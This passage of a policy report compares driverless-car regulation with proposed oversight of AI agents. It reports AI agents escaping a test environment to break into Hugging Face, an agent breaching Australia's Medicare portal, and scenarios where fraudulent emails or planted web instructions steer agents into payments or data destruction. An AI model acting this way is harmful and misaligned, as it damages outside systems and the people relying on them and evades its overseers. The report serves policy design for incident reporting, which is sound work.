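Motor insurance offers a partial solution to the third problem. In Britain, the insurer-funded Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents would attract many doubtful claims, because a broken leg is much better evidence of a car crash than a missing reservation is of an agent's mistake. Registering agents would reduce the need for such a fund.

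Compulsory insurance therefore looks practical for agents with a defined job and firm limits. If the Manchester agent can spend at most £5,000 and deal only with listed hotels, an insurer can estimate roughly what might go wrong and how much it would cost. It could also charge less if the firm restricted payments to an approved list of bank accounts. The insurer would have no sound basis for setting a premium for an agent that has unrestricted web access and can be given any task by an employee.

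### The market so far

Insurers have begun to sell cover for AI, though nobody has to buy it. The German insurer Munich Re has offered policies against AI systems underperforming since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla started selling liability cover for AI with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The same year, the San Francisco start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched with a plan to combine insurance, audits and a safety standard for agents. A developer that wants cheap insurance would then have a reason to pass the audit, even if no law required one.

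Other insurers have been trying to avoid the risk. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies. Since January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wordings to much of the American industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. A firm may therefore discover after an accident that its general insurance does not cover its agent. Careful firms are the most likely to buy special cover, so the victims of careless firms have the least protection. This is a good argument for compulsory insurance, but a government could hardly require it while few insurers were willing to sell it.

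### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The case is unusually simple in one respect, because OpenAI developed the model, ran the agents, gave them their task and supplied their tools. Interface's principle and the German keeper's rule would both make OpenAI answer for the damage. The outcome will therefore show little about how to divide responsibility among a developer, a deployer and a user.

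Under a Californian law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI might point to the previously unknown software flaw that let its agents escape. The state might reply that the agents had already hijacked accounts at Hugging Face in May, though the strength of that reply depends on what OpenAI knew at the time. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents did the damage.

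### Who could go to prison for what an agent did?

*Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) describes three models of criminal responsibility for AI from the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy. Under the first, the AI system is a tool, and the person who uses it to commit a crime is responsible. Under the second, people who create or deploy a system are responsible if the crime was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. Under the third, the AI system itself would be guilty if it had enough autonomy and moral agency.

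The tool model works well when a swindler sends an agent a false invoice, because deceiving an agent in order to steal is still theft or fraud. Britain's 2024 Act also makes it a specific offence in England and Wales to interfere unlawfully with a vehicle, a road or traffic equipment and so cause an automated vehicle to break traffic law and seriously injure someone. Planting instructions on a website to make other people's agents destroy data would be very similar.

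The second model might apply to a developer that released an agent knowing it would probably break into other people's systems. It is much less useful for the Hugging Face incident, because hacking offences usually require a person who intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI had told its agents to attack software in a test, but this does not mean any employee intended them to attack another company. Like the German engineers who took reasonable care, OpenAI's employees may have committed no offence.

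None of the four countries follows the last model for driverless vehicles, and they would gain little by using it for agents. A fine has no effect on software that owns no money, and convicting an agent could draw attention away from the company that profited from it. An authority can have a dangerous agent switched off without a trial.

The British offences of giving false safety information or withholding it would transfer to agents better than any of these models. It would be enough to prove, for example, that a developer told an authority its agent had never left its test environment when the developer's own records showed that it had. A prosecutor would not have to prove what the agent intended or why it misbehaved. This would work only if the developer had a duty to give an authority such information and a named manager were responsible for its accuracy.

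## How are incidents recorded, reported and investigated, and what would the same duties mean for agents?

A company can commit the offence of withholding safety information only if it has a duty to supply it. The most familiar such duty for driverless vehicles is to report crashes. American companies must report them to the federal government within days or weeks. German companies mainly have to store data and hand it over when an authority asks. Britain has not yet settled its detailed rules.

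### Who must report a crash?

In June 2021 NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, served 108 companies with its first standing order on crash reporting. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) describes a 24-hour reporting deadline. Early in 2025 there was speculation that the new administration would repeal the order. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the administration instead kept the order's basic structure and eased some of the duties.

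The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, so a company cannot avoid reporting because its software switched off just before impact. The company has five days to report a crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, sets off an air bag, leaves a vehicle needing a tow, or injures or touches a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For lesser crashes, the report is due by the 15th of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that figure, the company must still report if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved, but not if another car hit it.

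The order defines a crash broadly. A robotaxi that swerves and causes a van to hit a lamp post is involved in a crash even if the robotaxi touches nothing. A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it hears of one from any source, including a newspaper or a customer's complaint, so it cannot delay its report by saying it is still checking the facts. A late, incomplete or false report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

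The California DMV rules require companies that deploy driverless vehicles to send the DMV the full federal report on the same timetable, and this duty would continue even if NHTSA rescinded its order. Every quarter, the manufacturer must also report the miles each vehicle drove, the failures that affected its ability to drive, and the occasions when a Level 4 vehicle became immobilised. It must report even if nothing happened, so the DMV can tell a quarter without incidents from a missing report.

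A manufacturer lists the previous year's hard-braking events when it applies to deploy, but the quarterly reports on deployed vehicles do not include them. This omission is unfortunate because frequent hard braking may be a sign of near misses. The DMV can still ask about any incident, and a credible account on a public website is enough reason to do so, so a bystander's video posted online can start an inquiry. Police officers can also report traffic violations through notices of noncompliance.

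Germany relies on data that the vehicle's keeper must store. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, lists 13 kinds, including position, speed, software status, weather and commands sent to the vehicle. The events that trigger storage include accidents, near-accidents, unplanned swerves, operating faults and interventions by the technical supervisor. The KBA and the authority that approved the operating area can demand the data when they need it for their supervision. Section 1g sets no deadline for reporting a crash unprompted, but the manufacturer must immediately report any tampering it discovers with the vehicle or its communications.

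According to the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the ordinance also requires the vehicle to send data directly to the responsible authority "in certain situations or after certain events", but it does not specify which ones. Officials could perhaps base a system for prompt crash reporting on this requirement, though a clear rule would be better.

After an accident in Japan, the operator's staff must first alert the fire service, send someone to the scene to help, and report the accident to the police, as a human driver would. The public safety commission that permitted the service can demand further information.

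Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the government require companies to collect and share safety data, but the detailed duties will come in regulations. A company with a passenger-service permit must publish reports on its service, including what it does to keep passengers safe and serve disabled and older people.

| Regime | What triggers the duty | Who must act | Deadline and recipient | What the public can see |
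|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal order | A crash with the system on in the previous 30 seconds | Manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named | Five days or the 15th of the next month, to NHTSA | Most of each report |
| California | The same crashes, plus immobilised vehicles, system failures and mileage | The manufacturer | Federal deadlines for crashes and quarterly for the rest, to the DMV | The deployment rules require no publication |
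| Germany | Accidents, near-accidents, swerves, faults and supervisors' interventions | The keeper, who stores the data | On request, to the KBA or area authority | No routine publication, but researchers may receive non-personal data |
| Japan | An accident | The operator's staff | Immediately, to the fire service and police | The traffic law requires no publication |
| Great Britain | Regulations will decide | The self-driving entity and licensed operator | Regulations will decide | A yearly government report on the vehicles' performance |

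### What the recorder keeps

California requires each driverless vehicle to have a separate recorder that keeps at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision. The recorder must store the data in a form that nobody can alter, and the manufacturer must preserve the data for three years. A car at 25 miles an hour travels about 335 metres in 30 seconds, so the recording should cover its whole approach to a junction.

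Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist at that junction. The DMV can ask for camera footage that marks the objects the software was tracking, along with plots of their distance and the commands the software sent to the brakes and steering. These records can help distinguish between failures that would look the same to a witness. If the software never detected the cyclist, the engineers should look at the sensors or the training data. If it detected her early but predicted that she would stop, the prediction was wrong. If it ordered the car to brake in time and the car did not slow down, the brakes may have failed.

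Recorded data helped investigators reconstruct a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

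Germany's list would be less helpful in such a case. It covers what the vehicle did and the state of its systems, including whether the windscreen wipers were on, but not camera images or a record of the objects the software recognised. An investigator could establish that the car braked late without learning why. German law does give an injured person the right to obtain the stored data from the keeper if she needs them for a claim. It also lets the KBA give non-personal data to universities and other research bodies. An expert statement to the Bundestag on the 2021 bill called the planned data collection inadequate and proposed that a neutral body hold the data in trust and pass them on in anonymous form.

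Japan's technical rules require the recorder to log when the automated system switches on or off, and to hold at least six months of records or 2,500 events. These records help establish whether a person or the system was driving, but they are much less useful for understanding a mistake in perception.

### Investigating to punish and investigating to learn

A regulator may use a crash report to order a recall or fine a company, so the engineers who wrote the software have some reason to tell the regulator no more than they must. This is why aviation has long had separate investigators who look for causes and do not impose penalties.

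In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a road crash and recommend changes, but only NHTSA can order a recall or impose a fine. The law bars litigants from using the board's reports as evidence in a claim for damages. A serious robotaxi crash may therefore lead to two federal investigations that duplicate some work, but an engineer can discuss a design mistake with the board without speaking to the agency that might penalise it.

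Britain plans a similar separation. The Automated Vehicles Act provides for statutory inspectors to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles, and expressly excludes establishing blame or liability from their role. They will have legal powers to enter premises, take evidence and demand information. A regulator may still sanction the company, and the police may still look for a crime, but each will have to conduct its own inquiry.

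Germany has independent investigators for aviation and rail accidents but none for road accidents. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms, but it also approves the vehicles. It therefore has a conflict of interest when it investigates a crash that it should perhaps have foreseen.

On 29 October 2023, one of the driverless carts at Eiheiji touched a bicycle parked beside the path. The cart was carrying passengers, but nobody was hurt. The operator suspended the service, which had opened five months earlier. The developers found that the cart's image recognition had not been trained enough on pictures of bicycles without riders. They retrained it, and the service resumed in March 2024.

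Under the American order, the company could have reported this collision in the following month's batch, as a vehicle hitting an object and causing little damage. The bicycle had no rider, so the five-day rule would not have applied. Japan got a diagnosis and a repair, but the service stopped for four and a half months. The pause was reasonable for a few carts on a footpath, where the cart could have hit a child instead. Stopping a city's whole robotaxi fleet after every such collision would be excessive, and would discourage operators from reporting them.

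Japan had no road-accident investigator with its own legal powers at the time. A committee at the Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis studied automated-vehicle accidents for the transport ministry and the police, but it relied on cooperation. Japanese police routinely investigate road injuries as possible crimes, so operators could fear that honest answers would help prosecutors. In 2024 a government panel recommended an independent investigator for these accidents, and transport ministry advisers later favoured giving the role to the Japan Transport Safety Board, which already investigates aircraft, train and ship accidents.

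### How far can anyone trust the crash figures?

The most obvious weakness of the federal reports is that they omit mileage, so they don't show crash rates. A company that reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles has a lower rate (2 per million miles) than one that reports 10 crashes in one million miles (10 per million miles). California's quarterly mileage reports make this calculation possible within the state, but nobody can make it for the whole country from the federal reports alone.

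NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) replies to such criticism that the order provides early warning of possible defects and is not currently a source of normalised comparisons. A single report of a car driving through a flooded road, for example, may be enough to start an investigation, whatever the company's mileage. This is a fair defence of the order, but it doesn't justify politicians and companies using the raw totals to rank robotaxis.

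Robotaxi crash counts are also hard to compare with those of human drivers, because robotaxi companies must report many small bumps, while people often settle similar ones privately. NHTSA's *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* estimates that police reports miss about 60% of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that cause injuries. A robotaxi could therefore have more recorded crashes than a human driver and still be safer. NHTSA also raised its reporting threshold in 2025, so a fall in reports after June of that year does not prove that driving improved.

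Several companies can report the same crash, which is one reason NHTSA warns that totals in some of its charts may exceed the number of crashes. The 2025 order reduces this double counting by requiring only one report per crash unless the companies have materially different information.

The order also lets companies claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA does not have to accept the claim. These three parts are among the most useful to outside researchers. In 2025 Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes in Texas, while Waymo made its own public. Trade secrets deserve some protection, but a company can usually describe a crash, such as a car reversing into a post, without revealing how its software works.

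Companies can also suffer for being candid, because one with excellent sensors and diligent staff will find and report more minor crashes than a careless rival. NHTSA's broad definition of notice makes it harder for a company to ignore a complaint, but does not require it to search its data for crashes nobody has mentioned. Fines discourage outright concealment, such as Cruise's failure to fully disclose its 2023 collision to officials, but they do not reward companies for looking for unreported crashes.

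Aviation has a partial remedy in confidential reporting. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to a programme run by NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, although accidents and crimes do not qualify. A similar programme for robotaxi engineers could supplement compulsory crash reports but should not replace them, because an injured cyclist's case should not depend on an engineer choosing to volunteer information.

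Several people asked NHTSA to collect reports of near misses too. It refused in May 2026, saying that this would add to the reporting burden and that its existing reports were better for identifying cases to investigate. NHTSA estimates that the present system takes the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, about the work of ten full-time employees. The industry could therefore handle some additional reporting, though perhaps not a report on every sudden stop. Germany's requirement to store data from near-accidents is a good compromise, provided that the KBA requests the data.

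### What AI developers must report

Laws on AI developers also require incident reports, but mainly for disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

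Four kinds of event qualify. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The second and third are loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to the model itself, but each counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

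New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also covered a model acting without a user's request, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the definitions much closer to California's, so New York will receive reports sooner, but about a similarly narrow set of events.

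The EU's AI Act defines incidents more widely. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act also requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for those systems.

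### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

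SB 53 would probably not have required a report. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the minor effects fell far short of $1 billion in damage. Only the provision on deceiving the developer might have applied, but breaking into someone else's portal does not in itself deceive OpenAI. The RAISE Act was not yet in force and has much the same gap. If the portal had been German, the EU's duty might well have applied, because access to health records could breach data protection law. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, and the portal's owner might have had to wait for officials to pass it on.

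Ordinary privacy law has a different weakness, in that it works only when an organisation knows about a breach. Australia requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify the people affected if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. But an agent may leave few traces, and the best evidence may be in the logs of a company on another continent. After a car crash, by contrast, the victim or a witness can usually call the police.

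A rule like NHTSA's would have suited this incident better. It would require the developer to report within five days of notice, regardless of how severe the damage was, and without waiting to confirm every detail. If OpenAI knew of the breach by the end of June, Australia would have heard about it by 5 July, but if OpenAI discovered it only in September, a short deadline would have changed little. The law would also need to require developers to monitor their agents for such incidents, because they will seldom find any to report otherwise.

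An incident report to the US government would also be of limited use to Australia if the US government did not share it. A developer should have to tell the owner of the affected system directly, as well as a regulator, unless the police ask it to wait.

### An agent's collision and near miss

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a collision could be any unauthorised action that enters, changes, discloses or uses up something belonging to another person, or that contributes to such an event. The Medicare breach would qualify even if the agent copied nothing, and so would paying the Manchester firm's deposit to a swindler. Booking the last forty rooms in a hotel would not, because beating other guests to them is ordinary competition.

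An agent deleting its own firm's files by mistake would resemble a single-vehicle crash. NHTSA requires reports of those crashes because they can reveal a fault that will later hurt someone else. A regulator could likewise require reports of such deletions, at least if the firm could not restore the files.

Serious incidents involving agents should be reported within days, including unauthorised entry into another organisation's system, disclosure of personal records and substantial financial loss. Smaller incidents could go into a monthly return. The return should state how many tasks the agents performed, so that the authority does not repeat the federal mistake of collecting crash reports without mileage. Either the deployer or the developer could file a report, but both should do so if they have different information. The deployer knows what was lost, while the developer may know that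 the same fault has affected other customers.

A near miss would be an action that would have caused a collision if another system or a person had not stopped or reversed it. A payment to the swindler would count if the bank refused it or an employee noticed the changed account number in time. An attempt to order paper from an unlisted supplier would not count, as long as nobody could have been harmed. Without that limit, an authority would receive millions of reports of harmless refusals, too many to read. The German approach suits agents well because the bank and the login systems already log their refusals. The firm could store the near misses, report monthly totals, and supply the details on request.

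California's requirement to record the 30 seconds before a collision would be far too short for an agent, which might read a fraudulent email on Monday and make a payment because of it on Friday. The record should therefore cover the whole task, including the instructions, the outside text the agent read, the programs it used, its permissions, the model version and any human approvals. A separate system must keep this record where the agent cannot alter it. Because the record would contain other people's messages and perhaps their medical details, keeping it for three years would be hard to justify when nothing went wrong. A firm could delete the records of uneventful tasks after a few months and keep the full record only after an incident or near miss.

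Independent investigation would be valuable for agents too. After the break-in at Hugging Face, inspectors with Britain's statutory powers could have examined OpenAI's safeguards without OpenAI's consent, which the outside researchers needed. An inspectorate for agents would need staff who understand AI models. It would also need agreements with other countries, because the agent, its developer and the damaged system may all be in different countries.

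## How is permission changed, suspended or withdrawn, and could that work for agents?

When an authority learns that a driverless car is dangerous, it can withdraw the company's permission, suspend it until the company makes repairs, or restrict where and how the cars run. California has the most experience with this. Its DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in October 2023 and barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026.

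### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city centre and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, and its software mistook the collision for one, so it set off again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over was a safety feature meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but it made her injuries worse.

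More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to a later inquiry by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Cruise's staff met DMV officials that day and played a video of the crash. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept the officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, because they expected the video to show it. The firm found that Cruise's staff had used bad judgement, but it found no plan to deceive the officials.

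The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers the same day. Two days later Cruise also stopped its driverless cars in every other state, although California had no power there. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and its chief executive resigned.

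In 2024, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, in addition to the $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. The total was about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

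The suspension had far more effect than the fines. It took the cars off Californian roads in a day, and Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again. Cruise resumed testing with safety drivers in other states before its owner gave up on the business, so the suspension alone did not end it, but by then the company had lost a year in its competition with Waymo.

The DMV needed to know what had happened before it could use its power. For 22 days after the collision, Cruise's cars kept driving with software that could drag another person. The DMV could have acted on 3 October if someone at the meeting had plainly described the car's second movement. Cruise might also have received a milder order, because misrepresentation was one of the two grounds for the suspension.

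### A traffic notice without a fine

Most bad driving is much less serious than this. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because it had no driver (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Since July 2026, a Californian officer who sees such a violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer. The notice records the alleged violation, its time and place, and the car's number plate, and confirms that the automated system was on.

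The California DMV announced that police could now "cite" robotaxi companies, but its rules don't provide for a fine. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send the DMV the officer's notice or information about the incident, or 24 hours if the officer asks for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The DMV can then demand video and sensor data.

Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety expert whom Rodriguez interviewed, doubts that this matters much. He argues that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that keeping score might motivate it just as well. He thinks the important question is what happens after the notice.

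The DMV can respond with restrictions instead of a suspension. It can reduce the number of cars, their hours, or the roads and weather in which they drive, or require a safety driver. In 2023 it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and it can now order such a cut. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but a restriction can start at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard. The manufacturer then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The DMV must lift the order once officials are satisfied, based on the manufacturer's data, that the problem is solved.

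### Waymo's ban from the freeways

The DMV soon used its power to act immediately. On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes closed for roadworks. The company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported that Waymo told NHTSA about more than a dozen such incursions. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported that the cars returned in late July, after Waymo updated the software.

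On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day one tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. It told KQED that these incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

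The ban does not affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the company must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. Like Cruise, Waymo stopped operating in other states too, but only on freeways.

The DMV acted six days after the first November incident, and the order fits the problem well. Nobody had been hurt (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and shutting down a service with half a million trips a week would have been hard to defend. Officials who can bar a service from one kind of road have less reason to wait for an injury. But the DMV did not announce the ban until 17 November, which was a poor way to treat road workers and passengers.

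In the statement MyNewsLA quotes, the DMV relied on the incidents themselves and did not mention any notice of noncompliance. The notices may prove more useful for minor violations that no official would otherwise count, such as a car regularly stopping in cycle lanes.

### Powers in Germany, Japan and Britain

A German state authority can stop a service in one place by revoking the area approval, while the KBA can stop it everywhere by revoking the vehicle permit. A company can normally delay either order by formally objecting, unless the authority declares the order immediately enforceable. In Japan, the public safety commission can revoke its permission or suspend it for up to six months. After an accident or violation, the local police chief can also provisionally suspend it for up to 30 days. This lets a nearby official act quickly, but the commission has to make a considered decision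 before the 30 days run out. At Eiheiji, the operator stopped the carts itself.

Britain's powers are the broadest on paper. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's consent if the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test, the company has not met a requirement, or the vehicle has committed even one traffic infraction. If the secretary only suspects one of these grounds, they may suspend or temporarily vary the authorisation while they investigate, but the measure must end if the inquiry does not confirm the suspicion.

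The transport secretary can also order a company to change how it works, or impose a penalty that grows daily until the company complies. Regulations will set the maximum penalty, which may depend on turnover. Basing it on turnover could make the penalty large enough to matter to a company like General Motors.

When the self-driving feature of a privately owned car is suspended, the owner loses the legal immunity that applies while the car drives itself. Someone who has not heard of the suspension could therefore become legally responsible for the car's mistakes. To address this, the Act requires measures to reduce the chance that people unknowingly use a suspended feature.

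Britain makes it an offence to give false safety information or to withhold safety information, which addresses the weakness that the Cruise case exposed. An individual can be imprisoned for up to five years, and an applicant can commit either offence before it has any authorisation. Having taken all reasonable precautions is a defence. If the hidden danger then kills or seriously injures someone, the offence is more serious and the maximum sentence is 14 years.

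If these offences had applied in San Francisco, prosecutors could have asked whether Cruise's account of 2 October was misleading and whether its staff had taken enough care to ensure officials saw the whole video. The 14-year offence could have applied if a second car had dragged somebody in the three weeks after the meeting, but not to the woman's injuries, which had already happened. The offence therefore gives a company a strong reason to correct a misleading account quickly.

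### When does new software need new approval?

A car's permission may also become outdated when the car changes. California requires an amended permit for seven kinds of change. Five alter the approved domain, and the other two are a different level of automation and a new make or model of vehicle. Inside Global Tech warns manufacturers to allow time for amendments, because each one brings new mileage and safety-case duties.

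The 25,000 test miles for ordinary cars are a small part of the delay. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a hundred cars could drive them in ten hours, though a start-up with five cars would need just over eight days of continuous driving. The DMV's review takes longer because its two checks can take 30 business days each, or about twelve weeks in total. By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 8,300 miles.

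A software update is not in itself one of the seven changes. Waymo could rewrite the code that recognises traffic cones without triggering the 25,000-mile requirement, as long as the cars kept to the same roads and conditions. The rules even require manufacturers to certify that they will update their software when necessary for safety. Leaving updates off the list makes sense, because twelve weeks of paperwork could keep a known fault on the road. But it also means an update can make driving worse without any official having examined it first, and Waymo's repair did not keep its cars out of roadworks.

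Japan examines some software updates before companies distribute them. Its licensing system for wireless updates dates from November 2020, according to Tada's *Efforts of Road Transport Bureau, MLIT For the Realization of Automated Driving*. A company needs the transport ministry's permission to distribute software that could, if faulty, take a vehicle outside the safety standards. The ministry checks the modified vehicle and the company's ability to manage updates.

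UN Regulation 156, which the EU and Japan apply, makes a similar division. The manufacturer first obtains a certificate for its update management system. It must then record every software version and determine whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If one does, the manufacturer must seek an extension of the approval or a new one. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. The authority relies on the manufacturer to recognise when an update needs approval, but it has checked beforehand that the manufacturer has a sound way to do this.

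### An agent that changes every month

Suppose that in one month the firm connects the Manchester booking agent to the payroll system, an employee tells the agent to choose non-refundable rooms when they are at least a fifth cheaper, and the developer replaces the underlying model with a newer one.

California's list deals well with the first change. Access to payroll is like permission to use a new type of road, so the firm should need approval before it connects the agent. The employee's instruction is less important, because the bank still refuses any payment above £5,000. An authority could let deployers change instructions freely within approved limits, as long as they record the changes. But an instruction to stop asking an employee before paying should count as a change to the limits.

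Replacing the model is the hardest case. It is like putting a different car on the same streets, which requires an amended permit in California. But if the developer replaced the model every eight weeks, a twelve-week review would not finish before the next version was ready, and the firm would have to use either an outdated agent or an unapproved one.

The UN approach is faster but depends on knowing what a change affects, which is hard to establish for a language model. An engineer can often establish that new headlight software does not affect the brakes. Ullrich and colleagues found that even fine-tuning voids a model's earlier validation, so a new model may change anything the agent does. Every model replacement would therefore count as important, and the developer would have to seek approval each time.

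An authority could instead approve the limits on the agent and the procedure for changing its model. A new model would first have to pass tests the authority had approved. It would then handle a small share of real bookings, with an employee approving each one, and the developer would restore the old model if the results were worse. The firm's bank and login systems would enforce the same limits throughout.

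Such a trial would catch a large deterioration but could miss a small one. Suppose the old model makes one harmful booking in 1,000. If the new one makes one in 100, the chance of seeing at least one in 500 trial bookings is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If it makes one in 500, the chance is only 63%, and even the old model would have a 39% chance of making at least one. That uncertainty is tolerable for an agent that books hotels within a spending limit, but not for one that changes patients' prescriptions, whose developer should wait for a full review.

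The procedure also requires the developer to keep the old model available for some months and to tell deployers about every replacement. A firm that uses a model over the internet may otherwise learn of the change only when its agent starts behaving differently. If the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, anyone who has downloaded them can keep the old version or alter it, and the developer may never know.

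### What would a suspension switch off?

Most of California's restrictions have an equivalent for the Manchester agent:

| Restriction on robotaxis | Equivalent for the agent | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cars | Fewer bookings at once | The developer, on its servers |
| Fewer roads | No payments, or no new hotels | The bank and the firm's login systems |
| Shorter hours | Office hours only | The firm's login systems |
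| A safety driver | An employee approves every booking | The software that passes on the agent's requests |

An authority would also have to decide whose agent to restrict. If the Manchester firm had carelessly given its agent access to a bank account, the order should apply only to that firm. But if a certain kind of email could deceive the model, every product built on the model might have the same fault. Suspending one booking agent would leave the others exposed, and suspending the model would also stop harmless uses such as translating menus. The authority would do better to stop all agents that use the model from making payments until the developer had fixed the fault.

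The developer could carry out such an order within minutes for agents on its own servers, provided it could tell which ones made payments. It could not do so for agents running on publicly released weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The authority could still order the firms it had licensed to stop, and banks could block payments from agents they recognised, but a swindler with a copy would ignore both measures.

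### Customers who depend on the agent

A Cruise passenger could take a bus or a taxi, and a Waymo passenger now has a longer ride. But if 10,000 firms used one agent to run their payrolls and an authority suspended it on the 28th of the month, many thousands of people might not be paid. The staff who used to do the work may have left, and a rival agent might not help, because it could use the same model.

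Officials would hesitate before giving such an order, and the developer's lawyers would point out the consequences. The more firms depended on an agent, the less credible the threat of suspension would be. An authority should therefore ask about this dependence before it grants permission. EU law already requires banks and insurers to have exit strategies for the outside computer services that support their critical functions. A firm that wanted to use an agent for payroll could likewise have to show how it would pay people without the agent for a month, and practise doing so once a year. The hotel-booking firm would hardly need such a plan, because an employee could make the bookings by telephone.

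The order could also reduce the harm. It might forbid new tasks at once but give employees two days to finish or cancel the open ones, using a list of what the agent had promised and to whom. If somebody had hijacked the agent, the authority would have to cut off its access immediately and accept some disruption.

Before lifting a suspension, the authority would need better evidence than the developer's assurance that it had fixed the fault. This evidence is easier to get for agents than for vehicles, because a tester can recreate the incident exactly, with the same email, accounts and instructions, and run it thousands of times against the repaired version. Recreating a night of roadworks on Route 101 would take more work. But a developer could pass that test by training the model to reject that particular email. The authority should therefore have an outside tester write new emails that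 use the same trick, and keep them from the developer until the test is over.

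## What have these regimes achieved so far?

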